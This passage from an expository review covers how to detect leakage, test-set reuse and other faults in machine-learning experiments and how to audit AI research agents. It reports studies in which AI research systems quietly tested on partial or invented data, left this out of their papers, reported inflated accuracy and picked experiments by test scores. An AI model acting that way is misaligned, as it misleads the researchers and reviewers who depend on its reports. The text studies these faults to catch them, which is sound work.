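
where S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review.

A test score can also look like stronger evidence than it is when a reviewer sees only part of the experiment. The earlier classifiers had a true accuracy of 80% and were tested on 1,000 items. A single planned run would score 82.4% or more about 3% of the time, so that score looks like good evidence of a better model. But the best of 20 independent runs would score that high about 44% of the time. The reviewer needs to know the number of runs to interpret the score, just as Ought's judges needed the rest of the review.

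### Data sets that changed without notice

AI systems that carry out a whole study can leave a complete record of it, so a reader can compare what the system did with what its paper reports. Luo and colleagues did this for two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, so the systems' language models could not have learned the answers from the web.

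Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels to detect peeking at test data. Even a model that had found the exact rule could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

Neither system peeked at the test set in its 20 runs, but both sometimes changed the data. In one run, Agent Laboratory tested on only part of the data and scored 71%, just above the limit of 70%. In another, it created its own data set, explaining in its logs that this was a way to work faster. It mentioned neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five runs and did not always disclose this in its papers. It reported 100% accuracy in three of those runs.

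When a program loads a valid data set that isn't the one named in the task, each step can still look reasonable, because the program trains a model and calculates its accuracy correctly. To find the error, a reviewer would have to check the loaded data set against the task.

The systems also made questionable choices of data sets and accuracy measures. When asked to pick four of 20 data sets, Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy data sets 47% of the time when it could see the best earlier scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't. When Luo and colleagues offered two equally suitable measures of accuracy, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one they listed first. They found no sign that either system picked the measure with the more flattering result.

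The clearest fault was selecting experiments by their test scores. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked the system to choose again. The table gives the results of 200 trials for each condition.

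| System and candidate | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |

If the systems had not used the test scores, the two columns would have differed only by chance. A reviewer with access to the selection program could find this fault from that program alone, because its inputs include the test scores, but a reader of the finished paper sees only the winning experiment.

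### The paper alone and the full record

Luo and colleagues then tested how much the record helps an AI auditor. For each of four kinds of fault, they prepared 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each one. A false alarm is a sound project that the auditor flagged.

| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
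|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of data sets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as random guessing when given only the paper. Adding logs and code improved detection of every type of fault, but the auditor still missed a third of the cases of selection after seeing results.

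A false-alarm rate of 30% would be a serious problem where faults are less common than in this experiment. The auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects overall. If one project in ten had a fault, the auditor would correctly flag about 8 of every 100 projects and wrongly flag 27, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false.

This is good evidence that seeing more of an experiment helps, but it does not show which additional material matters. The auditor received the logs and code together, so their separate effects are unknown. The auditor was also told what fault to look for, and Luo and colleagues had planted many of the faults by hand. No condition tested step-by-step review, because even the auditor with only the paper had a summary of the whole experiment rather than the complete details of one step.

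Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in *DiscoveryAgent*. They took 50 claims from each of three AI systems' reports on classifying stars and altered 25 of each 50 to exaggerate the results. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited the claims from their own system, its F1 was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. To score as low as 0.268, the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

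The altered claims were designed to contradict the record, which makes them easier to find than a fault in the research itself. One alteration did concern such a fault, and all three auditors missed it even though they had the full record. A report had warned that its system used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it, and Queen and colleagues deleted the warning. The evidence for the fault was scattered across separate experiments, and no single entry contained all of it.

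The same paper describes a test in which eight human reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in a paper about protein mutations. Four had only the paper and its code, and just one of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the research records and an AI agent to help search them, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were small, and the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the records and how much from the agent. But having all the code did little to help the first group find the errors in an hour.

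### Sound results that fail together

A reviewer can assess every result correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them together. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, discuss this problem in safety research done by AI agents. They imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new AI model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

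Suppose five experiments support a method, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose all five use the same train-test split, there is a 5% chance the split leaks, and a leak would invalidate every result. The chance that all five are wrong is then at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high. Adding 45 more experiments on the same split would not bring that chance below 5%.

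The reviewers of the individual experiments could not detect this difference. Each result can still have a 10% chance of error, with 5% from a leak and about 5% from other causes. Each review would be accurate, and the mistake would come from multiplying the five probabilities. Similarly, in research on civil war, two teams reused a data set whose missing values had already been filled in, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

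Checking results in pairs may not be enough either. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be connected even when no two are correlated. Suppose three results are each wrong half the time, and the number of wrong results is always odd. Any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth for independent results.

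Errors can share a source, such as the research methods, agents with the same training data and weights, or reviewers with the same biases. Checks of individual steps can also fail together. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of overlooking a visible bug, a second or third opinion is valuable. But more reviewers won't help if the fault is absent from the material they all receive, because every one of them will miss it.

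Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing ways of dividing up difficult judgements do not solve this problem. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person can settle it by judging one small point. This suits a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step holds, and Ought combined its judgements by a similar rule. Research findings are uncertain, however, so whoever combines them must also estimate how their errors are related. Relying on a few key papers would make that easier, but someone must be trusted to choose the right ones.

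Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how often such failures occur. Readers who distrust AI-generated research might also discount all of it, which would protect them from overconfidence but make them ignore its sound findings. Some shared causes are easy to find if someone keeps the right records. A list of the data split used for each result would expose the problem in the example, but a shared mistaken theory would be much harder to spot.

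### What smaller pieces make easier

Dividing a review into parts still has advantages. Each part takes less time and often less expertise to review, so more people can help, and an objection to one part shows where the fault is. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

A reviewer who has the whole paper can also fail to notice what it leaves out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined an AI system that judged whether reviewers' criticisms of papers in *Nature* and related journals were correct. In 41 of its 54 errors about correctness, the system found something in the paper that answered part of a criticism and then dismissed the whole criticism. Ought's judges, who read only fragments, made a similar mistake. The 2026 paper suggests splitting each criticism into separate claims and checking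 them one by one.

Reviewers also do worse when there is more to review. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five language models reviewed code changes, and their F1 on large changes was one-fifteenth of their F1 on small ones. Large changes may contain harder faults, though, so splitting them up would not necessarily close the gap.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches more directly. The researchers collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together, and asked language models to identify the step that had caused each failure. Models that read the log one step at a time found the exact step more often, but models that read the whole log at once did better when answers within two steps of it counted as correct. The best method found the exact step only 14.2% of the time, though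 the models were older ones such as OpenAI's o1. The task was also hard for people, and three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs.

The best evidence for review by parts comes from mathematics. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each proof as a set of modules, each with a list of premises, a conclusion and an argument from one to the other. The model then checked each module separately, assuming that any other modules used in the argument were correct. The software contracts described earlier work on the same principle.

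On 16 research-level proofs containing 24 known errors, the modular method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the model read the whole proof. Precision was almost the same, at 0.77 and 0.76 respectively. On competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight attempts, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false objections.

Writing out the premises helped expose an error in one proof. The proof had established that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which does not follow, since the set could contain 2 and −3. Each passage might look plausible alone, but the rewritten lemma put the earlier result next to the argument that used it, and the model found the mismatch.

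Barkallah and colleagues also had the model grade each step of the original proof, either in isolation or with the full solution attached. Both versions did worse than the complete method, so the improvement depended on stating what each part relied on as well as on making the parts small.

Barkallah and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to empirical science, but they tested it only on proofs. A proof is supposed to contain everything needed to justify its conclusion, so a model can usually recover the premises from the text. But an experiment may depend on the premise that nobody has used the test file to make a choice, and rewriting the paper cannot establish whether that is true.

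### Small parts with the whole in view

Several recent systems check parts in detail while giving the reviewer access to the whole. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that reviewers who judge parts in isolation can raise false objections because they lack context. Their method divides a mathematical solution into halves and then smaller pieces. A language model searches each piece for errors with the full solution available, and a separate check tests whether each suspected error is real and serious.

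Nie and colleagues allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, the new method rejected 70.4% of invalid solutions, compared with 38.4% for repeated votes on the whole solution. On research-level problems, the figures were 58.0% and 35.9%. Like Ought, they chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring, but they did so for both methods. Some of the gain may also come from the second check rather than from dividing the solution.

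The difference matters for expert time. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, the number of solutions experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(p(1 − f)),

where r is the share of invalid solutions rejected and f the share of valid ones rejected. If only 5% of solutions are valid and the method wrongly rejects 5% of those, raising r from 38.4% to 70.4% cuts the number from about 13 to 7.

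*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) also found that checking at several scales worked best. Its method checks the whole proof first, then its halves, then smaller parts, and stops as soon as it finds an error. It sets a minimum size so that the parts are not too small to judge.

Someone still has to check how the parts fit together. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent AI system for mathematical research that reviews the sections of a proof and then the complete proof. The final review checks for results used under the wrong assumptions, definitions that change between sections, missing cases, and a conclusion that doesn't match the original problem. It also checks whether a claim that a section reviewer accepted only conditionally appears without its conditions in the final proof.

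A reviewer who sees the whole can still miss such conflicts. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for contradictions in documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Checking section by section missed conflicts between rules in different sections. Two methods that gave a model the entire document reported 25 possible conflicts, but human checkers found that none was real. The study's own method grouped related rules from across the document before checking them. It cost $11.12 per confirmed conflict, while methods that checked by section cost more than $58.

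Studies of code review seem to disagree about whether extra context helps. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 proposed changes to software. When shown only the changed lines, the models found 15 to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. All eight did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the changes and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added details about the code and its tests. Kumar attributes this to models losing focus in long texts, but 500 extra tokens is a small increase, so the kind of information added may have mattered more than the length.

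*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. A reviewer that saw only the changed lines often missed how a change affected the rest of the program. A model that could open any file and run the code found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. These results concern OpenAI's own product. The two studies are compatible because Kumar's models received a fixed selection of background material, while OpenAI's reviewer could look up whatever it needed to test a particular suspicion. A reviewer of an experiment could do the same with the team's files if the team had kept a record of every run.

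## Which checks catch which errors?

OpenAI's code reviewer could open any file it needed to check a suspicion, but a reviewer of an experiment has to know which records to ask for, and that depends on the error. The table shows which of the five kinds of check catch each of nine errors. It assumes that the notes attached to the data are true and complete, and that the run log contains the code, settings and scores of every run. "Sometimes" means that the check works only if the evidence happens to be there. The first "Yes" from the left in each row marks the narrowest check that is enough to catch the error.

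| Error | Step | Interface | Whole-program | Run-history | Outside-record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transform fitted before the split | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feature selection before the split | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copies across the split | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Shared patients or time order | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Illegitimate feature | No | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
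| Selection on test data | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Unreported runs | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Contamination | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unequal tuning | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |

The step check catches none of these errors because, for each one, some sound experiment would have given the reviewer the same material. A table of rescaled blood measurements looks the same whether the averages came from 800 training patients or from all 1,000. A note listing the patients used to calculate the averages shows which it was. For feature selection, the note should also state whether the step used the labels, because that largely determines how much damage to expect. A reviewer can also find both faults by reading the whole program, but has to trace the data through it. In the notebooks that Yang and colleagues analysed, the step that leaked and the training step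 were on average 293 lines apart.

To catch duplicated data, a reviewer needs a record of where the data came from. The code is enough if the program made the copies, but not if two public collections already shared some pictures before the team merged them. Repeated patients are also hard to find from the code, which can show that a split was random but not that rows 12 and 840 describe the same person. The reviewer needs patient numbers or dates, and also needs to know what the paper claims. Baygin and colleagues point out that researchers easily confuse the shape of a split with the unit it divides, and that even an elaborate set of folds is wrong if it divides records when the claim concerns new patients. To catch a column that gives away the answer, the reviewer needs to know when each value was recorded. More code would not help, because a program treats a column of prescriptions like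 any other column.

A note can only help if someone inside the project can write it. The scoring step can record each use of the test file on the file itself, and an interface check then catches selection on test data. This doesn't catch all unreported runs, because a team may have tried several data sets or exclusion rules without scoring the same test file twice. No step of the final pipeline was involved in those runs, so none can record them. Similarly, a tuning program can record its own trials but not the weeks of manual attempts before it. If the baseline's score came from another paper, the record of its tuning must come from there too. For contamination, only the language model's developer has the training data needed to check.

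Most of these verdicts rest on reasoning about what each reviewer receives, but measurements support parts of the table. Yang and colleagues tested how well a program can find three kinds of fault in code, and Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor did better with logs and code than with the paper alone. No comparable experiment supports the "Yes" entries for interface checks.

### Labels that travel with the data

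An interface check works when a label gives a step the information it needs about the rest of the project. *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, proposed an early version. According to *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025), the researcher in this version tags every piece of data by whether a model may legitimately use it to predict a given target, and trains only on data tagged as legitimate.

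To protect the split, labels must also record which original records influenced each item. Call this set R(x) for an item x. A copy inherits the set of the item it came from. A synthetic customer made from two real ones gets the union of their sets. A rescaled row gets its own record plus every record used to calculate the scale. If T is the set of original records that the test items came from, the training step should accept its data only if

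R(x) ∩ T is empty for every training item x.

Researchers should rescale test rows with averages from the training data, but no test record may influence a training row.

In the photograph project, the collecting step would number the originals from 1 to 10,000, and the copying step would give each original's number to all four of its versions. If the splitting step still divided the 40,000 pictures at random, all four versions of an original would land on the same side with probability 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴, or 41%, so about 5,900 of the 10,000 numbers would appear on both sides. The training step would compare the two lists of numbers, find the overlap and stop. This check doesn't require the pictures or the copying program. If the splitting step instead kept all four versions of each original on the same side, the lists wouldn't overlap and training would go ahead.

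Keeping each eye on one side of the split still depends on the whole pipeline, but reviewers can now verify it by checking individual steps. One reviewer confirms that the copying program passes the numbers on correctly, and another confirms that the splitting program puts everything with the same number on the same side.

### A test set that works once

In *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, Roth builds labels into a software library with eight operations. The operation `split` divides a table into training, validation and test data. It stores a fingerprint of each part, calculated from the contents, together with a label for that part. Later operations look up the fingerprint before they run:

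- `fit` trains a model and refuses data that have the test label or no label.
- `evaluate` scores a model on validation data as often as the researcher likes, counts the calls, and refuses test data.
- `assess` scores a model on test data, marks those data as spent, and refuses them from then on, whichever model the researcher brings.

With this library, the team that tested fifty models and submitted the best would have received one test score and 49 error messages. Without it, a reviewer would have had to find and count every evaluation in the project. The library records whether the test data has been used, and a single step can check that record. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, also acts at each query but allows many queries within a budget.

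Roth designed the library for tables, and the same design would not prevent the fault in the photograph project. That fault occurs before the split, which is where the library starts labelling data. `split` accepts any input, so it would treat the 40,000 pictures as raw data, and every later check would pass. A variant called `split_group` keeps items with the same number together, but the researcher has to choose it and the pictures need numbers.

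Feature selection can go undetected in the same way. A researcher who selects columns with other software and then calls `split` receives a table with valid labels. Roth lists feature selection among the workflows that the library rejects, because `fit` accepts only tables that have passed through `split`, but concedes this gap for features that researchers derive by hand.

The library also doesn't reliably track test-set use. It treats a new random split of the same data as an unused test set, so a researcher could assess 20 models on 20 splits and report the best. Restarting the session clears the record, which is a serious gap for AI agents that start a new session with every prompt. One setting turns off all the checks, although this is at least visible in the code.

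Roth offers a testable guarantee that a workflow will not leak if it uses only the eight operations, in one session, with one split and no hand-made features. But the paper also permits ordinary cross-validation on a time series, because only the researcher knows that the order matters. The guarantee therefore covers time order and repeated patients only if the researcher picks the right kind of split.

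Roth has not tested whether the library reduces errors in practice, but proposes an experiment with about 25 students in each group. People may not use the library, or may use it for only part of their work, as happened with an earlier safeguard, the "pipelines" that many machine learning libraries offer to tie preprocessing to the training data. Yang and colleagues found pipelines in only 5.5% of public notebooks, and 18.1% of the notebooks that used them still had preprocessing leakage, often because part of the preprocessing was done outside the pipeline.

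An organisation can keep the test data away from the researchers so that it doesn't have to rely on their software. Yang and colleagues recommend this when one company hires another to build a model. The evaluator then has to know the data well enough to split them, and has to run the model locally and avoid reporting scores back repeatedly. Withholding only the labels protects less. In two Kaggle competitions that gave entrants the test inputs, Yang and colleagues' tool flagged preprocessing leakage in about 56% of the notebooks. Entrants commonly joined the training and test tables before processing them.

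When data are scarce, a single-use test set gives an imprecise estimate. If 40 of 200 patients are set aside, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of more than six percentage points. Nested cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing. An outer loop holds out each group of patients in turn, and an inner loop chooses the settings using only the others. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 settings, this takes 5 × (5 × 50 + 1) = 1,255 model fits, according to Baygin and colleagues' formula. Because no single file is reserved for testing, a rule that allows a test file to be used only once can't be applied, and a reviewer has to read the program to confirm that the loops are properly separate.

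### Software that reads the code

Another approach infers the labels by analysing the code, without changing the researcher's tools. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that does this for notebooks, documents that hold code in short cells beside its results. It classifies operations by whether they treat each row separately, combine rows, as an average does, or make new rows from old ones. It warns the researcher if test rows went into a combination that influenced the training data, or if the training and test sets both come from a table with duplicated rows.

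This check would catch the fault in the photograph project if one notebook contained both steps and used a copying function that the program recognises. The check could miss it if one script saved the pictures to disk and another loaded them.

It is rarely clear from code whether a researcher considers a file validation or test data. The program therefore treats any data used for evaluation more than once as validation data, and gives a warning if the notebook has no data used for evaluation only once. The warning disappears if the researcher deletes the rejected models from the notebook.

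To measure accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 100 random notebooks by hand, and the program could analyse 94 of them. Of its 41 alarms, 40 were correct, but it found only 40 of the 59 faults (68%). The reported accuracy of 92.9% is higher because it covers 282 yes-or-no decisions, three for each notebook, and most of the correct answers were "no". A program that never raised an alarm would have scored 79%. People find the task hard too, since the researchers had to correct their own labels for seven notebooks.

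The program reported at least one fault in 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks. It checks for faulty procedures, so this is not the share of notebooks with false results. When Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the notebooks, the faults often changed the accuracy only slightly or not at all.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts this analysis into a widely used code editor, where it highlights faults and offers repairs. The paper relies on accuracy figures from Yang and colleagues rather than measuring the tool's accuracy separately. Its own evaluation used 31 files and three student volunteers. For preprocessing leakage, the repair moves the split to an earlier line. For a reused test set, it can only insert a placeholder where the researcher should load new data. The printed example of that second repair is also wrong, because it prepares the new test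 data correctly but then passes the unprepared version to the model.

Alturayeif and Hassine trained classifiers to recognise leakage from 1,904 labelled samples of code. Their best result was an F2 score of 0.72, where

F2 = 5PR/(4P + R),

with precision P and recall R. The measure gives more weight to finding faults than to avoiding false alarms. Yang and colleagues' precision and recall also work out to an F2 of 0.72, though on different material, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either approach.

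*Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* defines a program as free of leakage if changing any one row of the input can alter the training data or the test data, but never both. Suppose a file contains the values 3, 9, 9 and 9, and the first two are for training. Rescaling all four together to run from 0 to 1 gives 0 and 1 for training and 1 and 1 for testing. If the first value were 9 instead of 3, all four would be equal and the program would produce only zeros. Changing that one row alters both sets, so the program leaks. Rescaling the training and test values separately removes the leak.

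The definition covers the photograph project, because changing an original photograph changes its copies in both the training and test sets. It does not cover two different photographs of one patient, because nothing in the program links them and changing either alters only one set. Taken literally, the definition is also too strict. It rules out the standard practice of rescaling test rows with averages from the training data, because changing a training row then alters both sets.

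Urban and colleagues' software tracks which rows of which file each table came from, and whether an operation has mixed them. To pass the check, training and test data must come from separate rows, and if they come from the same file, no operation may have mixed its rows. Urban and colleagues prove that programs in a small model language are free of leakage if they pass. Their software for real notebooks does not handle every feature of Python, so the proof does not fully carry over.

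On 2,111 notebooks from four Kaggle competitions, the software raised 27 alarms, of which four data scientists at Microsoft confirmed 25, or 93%. The confirmed alarms came from at most 16 notebooks, less than 1% of the total. Yang and colleagues' program had flagged about 56% of its Kaggle notebooks for preprocessing leakage alone. Differences in competitions and definitions may explain part of this gap, but it is too wide for either figure to be a safe estimate of how common leakage is on Kaggle. The 93% precision also does not measure how many faults the software missed.

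### Shuffled labels

A reviewer can also test a pipeline without reading its code, by giving it data on which only a faulty pipeline could score well. The usual method is to shuffle the labels at the start, so that nothing in the data can predict them, and then rerun every step. With two equally common classes, a sound pipeline should average 50% accuracy over many shuffles. If the average is higher, information about the test labels is reaching the model. The earlier simulation with 5,000 random predictors was in effect such a test.

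The result depends on whether the labels are shuffled before or after the copying step. If the reviewer of the photograph project shuffles the labels of all 40,000 pictures after copying, the four versions of an eye have unrelated labels, so recognising an eye no longer helps the model. The score falls to 50% and the faulty pipeline passes. If the reviewer instead shuffles the 10,000 original labels before copying, all four versions share one random label. A model that recognises every eye it saw in training then matches the shuffled label on 99.2% of the test pictures and guesses on the rest, for a score of 99.6%.

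Shuffling labels row by row also hides the leak when patients have several records and one unchanging diagnosis. Giving all of a patient's records the same shuffled label exposes it.

Moving the shuffle can also help locate a fault. Here the score is 99.6% when the shuffle comes before the copying and 50% when it comes after, which suggests that the fault is in the copying step.

Shuffling the labels reveals selection on test data only if the reviewer repeats the whole search. The best of 20 independent models on 1,000 shuffled items would average about 53%, but the winning model's program, rerun alone, would average 50%. The check misses several other errors entirely. A column that gives away the label, such as prescriptions for hypertension, no longer matches it after a shuffle, so the leak goes undetected. A language model that has memorised the true answers scores no better than chance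 on shuffled ones. Unequal tuning is also hidden, because both methods average 50% whatever their settings.

A quicker version of the test keeps the model's original predictions and shuffles only the labels they are compared with. Korkmaz (2026) used *bioLeak*, a software package for biomedical data, to run this version on 9,000 simulated data sets. Only some of them contained a real pattern that a sound model could learn. The table gives the share of data sets with a significant result.

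| Fault added to the data | No real pattern, 100 rows | No real pattern, 500 rows | Real pattern, 100 rows | Real pattern, 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% | 57% | 98% |
| Column with each patient's average outcome | 85% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Column with each batch's average outcome | 89% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Noisy copy of the outcome | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A measurement from the future | 9% | 9% | 65% | 100% |

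With a real pattern and 500 rows, the test flagged 98% of the faultless pipelines, because it detects any connection between predictions and outcomes, including the one a good model finds. Korkmaz acknowledges this and treats the cases without a pattern as the fairer measure of leak detection. In those cases, the test missed the measurement from the future because that measurement carried no information about the outcome. Retraining the model for each shuffle, the package's default, makes the test more accurate when there is no pattern, but a real pattern would still produce a significant result.

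Korkmaz calls the column with each patient's average outcome "subject overlap", but no patient appeared on both sides of the split. The leak came from the column itself, so the simulation does not measure whether the test would catch patients who appear on both sides.

The package also searches for single columns that nearly reproduce the label. In 50 simulated data sets for each fault, this search caught every noisy copy of the outcome and none of the other faults. It missed the copy when more noise was added. In a case study on survival with ovarian cancer, a noisier copy scored 0.54, below the package's alarm threshold of 0.90. A joint test of all the columns separated the faulty version from the sound one, but it also flagged sound data in simulations with a real pattern.

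### Impossible scores and new data

A researcher can also add errors to the labels to create a known ceiling. If a random share q of yes-or-no labels is reversed, a model with a true accuracy of a has an expected score of

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q,

which cannot exceed 1 − q as long as q is below one half. Luo and colleagues' test for peeking and Vieira and colleagues' bearing simulation both used a known ceiling.

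A score above the ceiling by more than chance allows is strong evidence of a fault, but a score below it proves little. With a fifth of the labels reversed, the ceiling is 80%, and a model that is truly 70% accurate should score 62%. A leak could therefore add up to 18 points without breaking the ceiling. As with shuffling, the reviewer has to add the errors early. Reversing the original labels before copying the photographs gives the copies the same errors, so a model that recognises eyes can score above the ceiling. If the reviewer reverses only the test labels after the split, the model will have memorised the correct labels and its score will stay below the ceiling. A giveaway column also won't push the score above the ceiling, because it predicts the true label and not the reversed one.

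Testing on new data exposes more kinds of error than either of these tests. A model that relied on duplicated records, patients it had seen in training, lucky selection or memorised benchmark items should do worse on new patients or questions that none of its developers had access to. But if a hospital's data include a column that gives away the diagnosis, next year's data probably will too. New data reveal this error only if the hospital records them at the time of prediction, before the diagnosis. A model that was tuned more than its baselines also keeps that advantage on new data.

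A lower score on new test data can have more than one cause. Roth cites the drop of 11 to 14 points on new ImageNet photographs as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues, who measured the drop, favoured the explanation that the new images were harder. They could compare many models and several versions of the new test set, but a team with one model and one new sample cannot separate the two causes.

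### False labels and missing records

A faulty step can write wrong labels. Suppose the copying program gives each of the 40,000 pictures a new number instead of passing on the old one. Every later check would pass, but the reviewer of the copying step has both its input and its output, and can see that one photograph has become four supposedly unrelated ones. With labels, a reviewer can find what would otherwise be a fault between steps by checking a single step. Deliberate falsification is harder to detect, but a reviewer can rerun a sample of steps on their stored inputs and compare the labels.

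Identity labels that come with the original data can't be checked against an earlier step. Suppose 500 people each appear twice among the 10,000 eye photographs, under different patient numbers, because they attended two clinics. With an 80:20 split by patient number, each pair has a 32% chance of being divided between the training and test sets, so about 160 people appear in both. They account for 8% of the 2,000 original photographs in the test set. If the model is right on 80% of new patients and on all familiar ones, the score rises from 80% to 81.6%. Splitting by patient number therefore still allows some leakage, but only from people whose identities are wrong.

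Comparing the contents of records can reveal some patients who appear more than once. In the ovarian cancer study, Korkmaz held out one of 14 source studies at a time and still found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples across training and test data. Korkmaz argues that these pairs did not inflate the result, because samples from the same study stay together, but any pair that crosses the split must come from two different studies. The search probably also matched many unrelated people, since 21,435 pairs among 2,015 samples average about 21 matches per sample. Only the hospitals' records could establish which pairs come from the same patient.

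A reader cannot tell from a run log whether the team left runs out. For test scores, an outside evaluator can solve this problem by holding the test data and counting how many times the team asks for a score. The team can still train models without recording them, but the evaluator counts every one that is scored on the test data. This does not help with unequal tuning, because the team tunes on validation data that it holds itself, so a reader still has to rely on the team's log to learn how many settings it tried for its own method and for the baseline.

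The record needed to check for contamination is held by another organisation, the language model's developer. The developer could release the model with a note listing which benchmarks it had searched for in the training data, how it searched, and what it found. An evaluator could then check each benchmark against the note before reporting a score, without access to the training data. While those data stay secret, outsiders can test the note's accuracy only with the imperfect detectors described earlier, or with questions written after the training ended.
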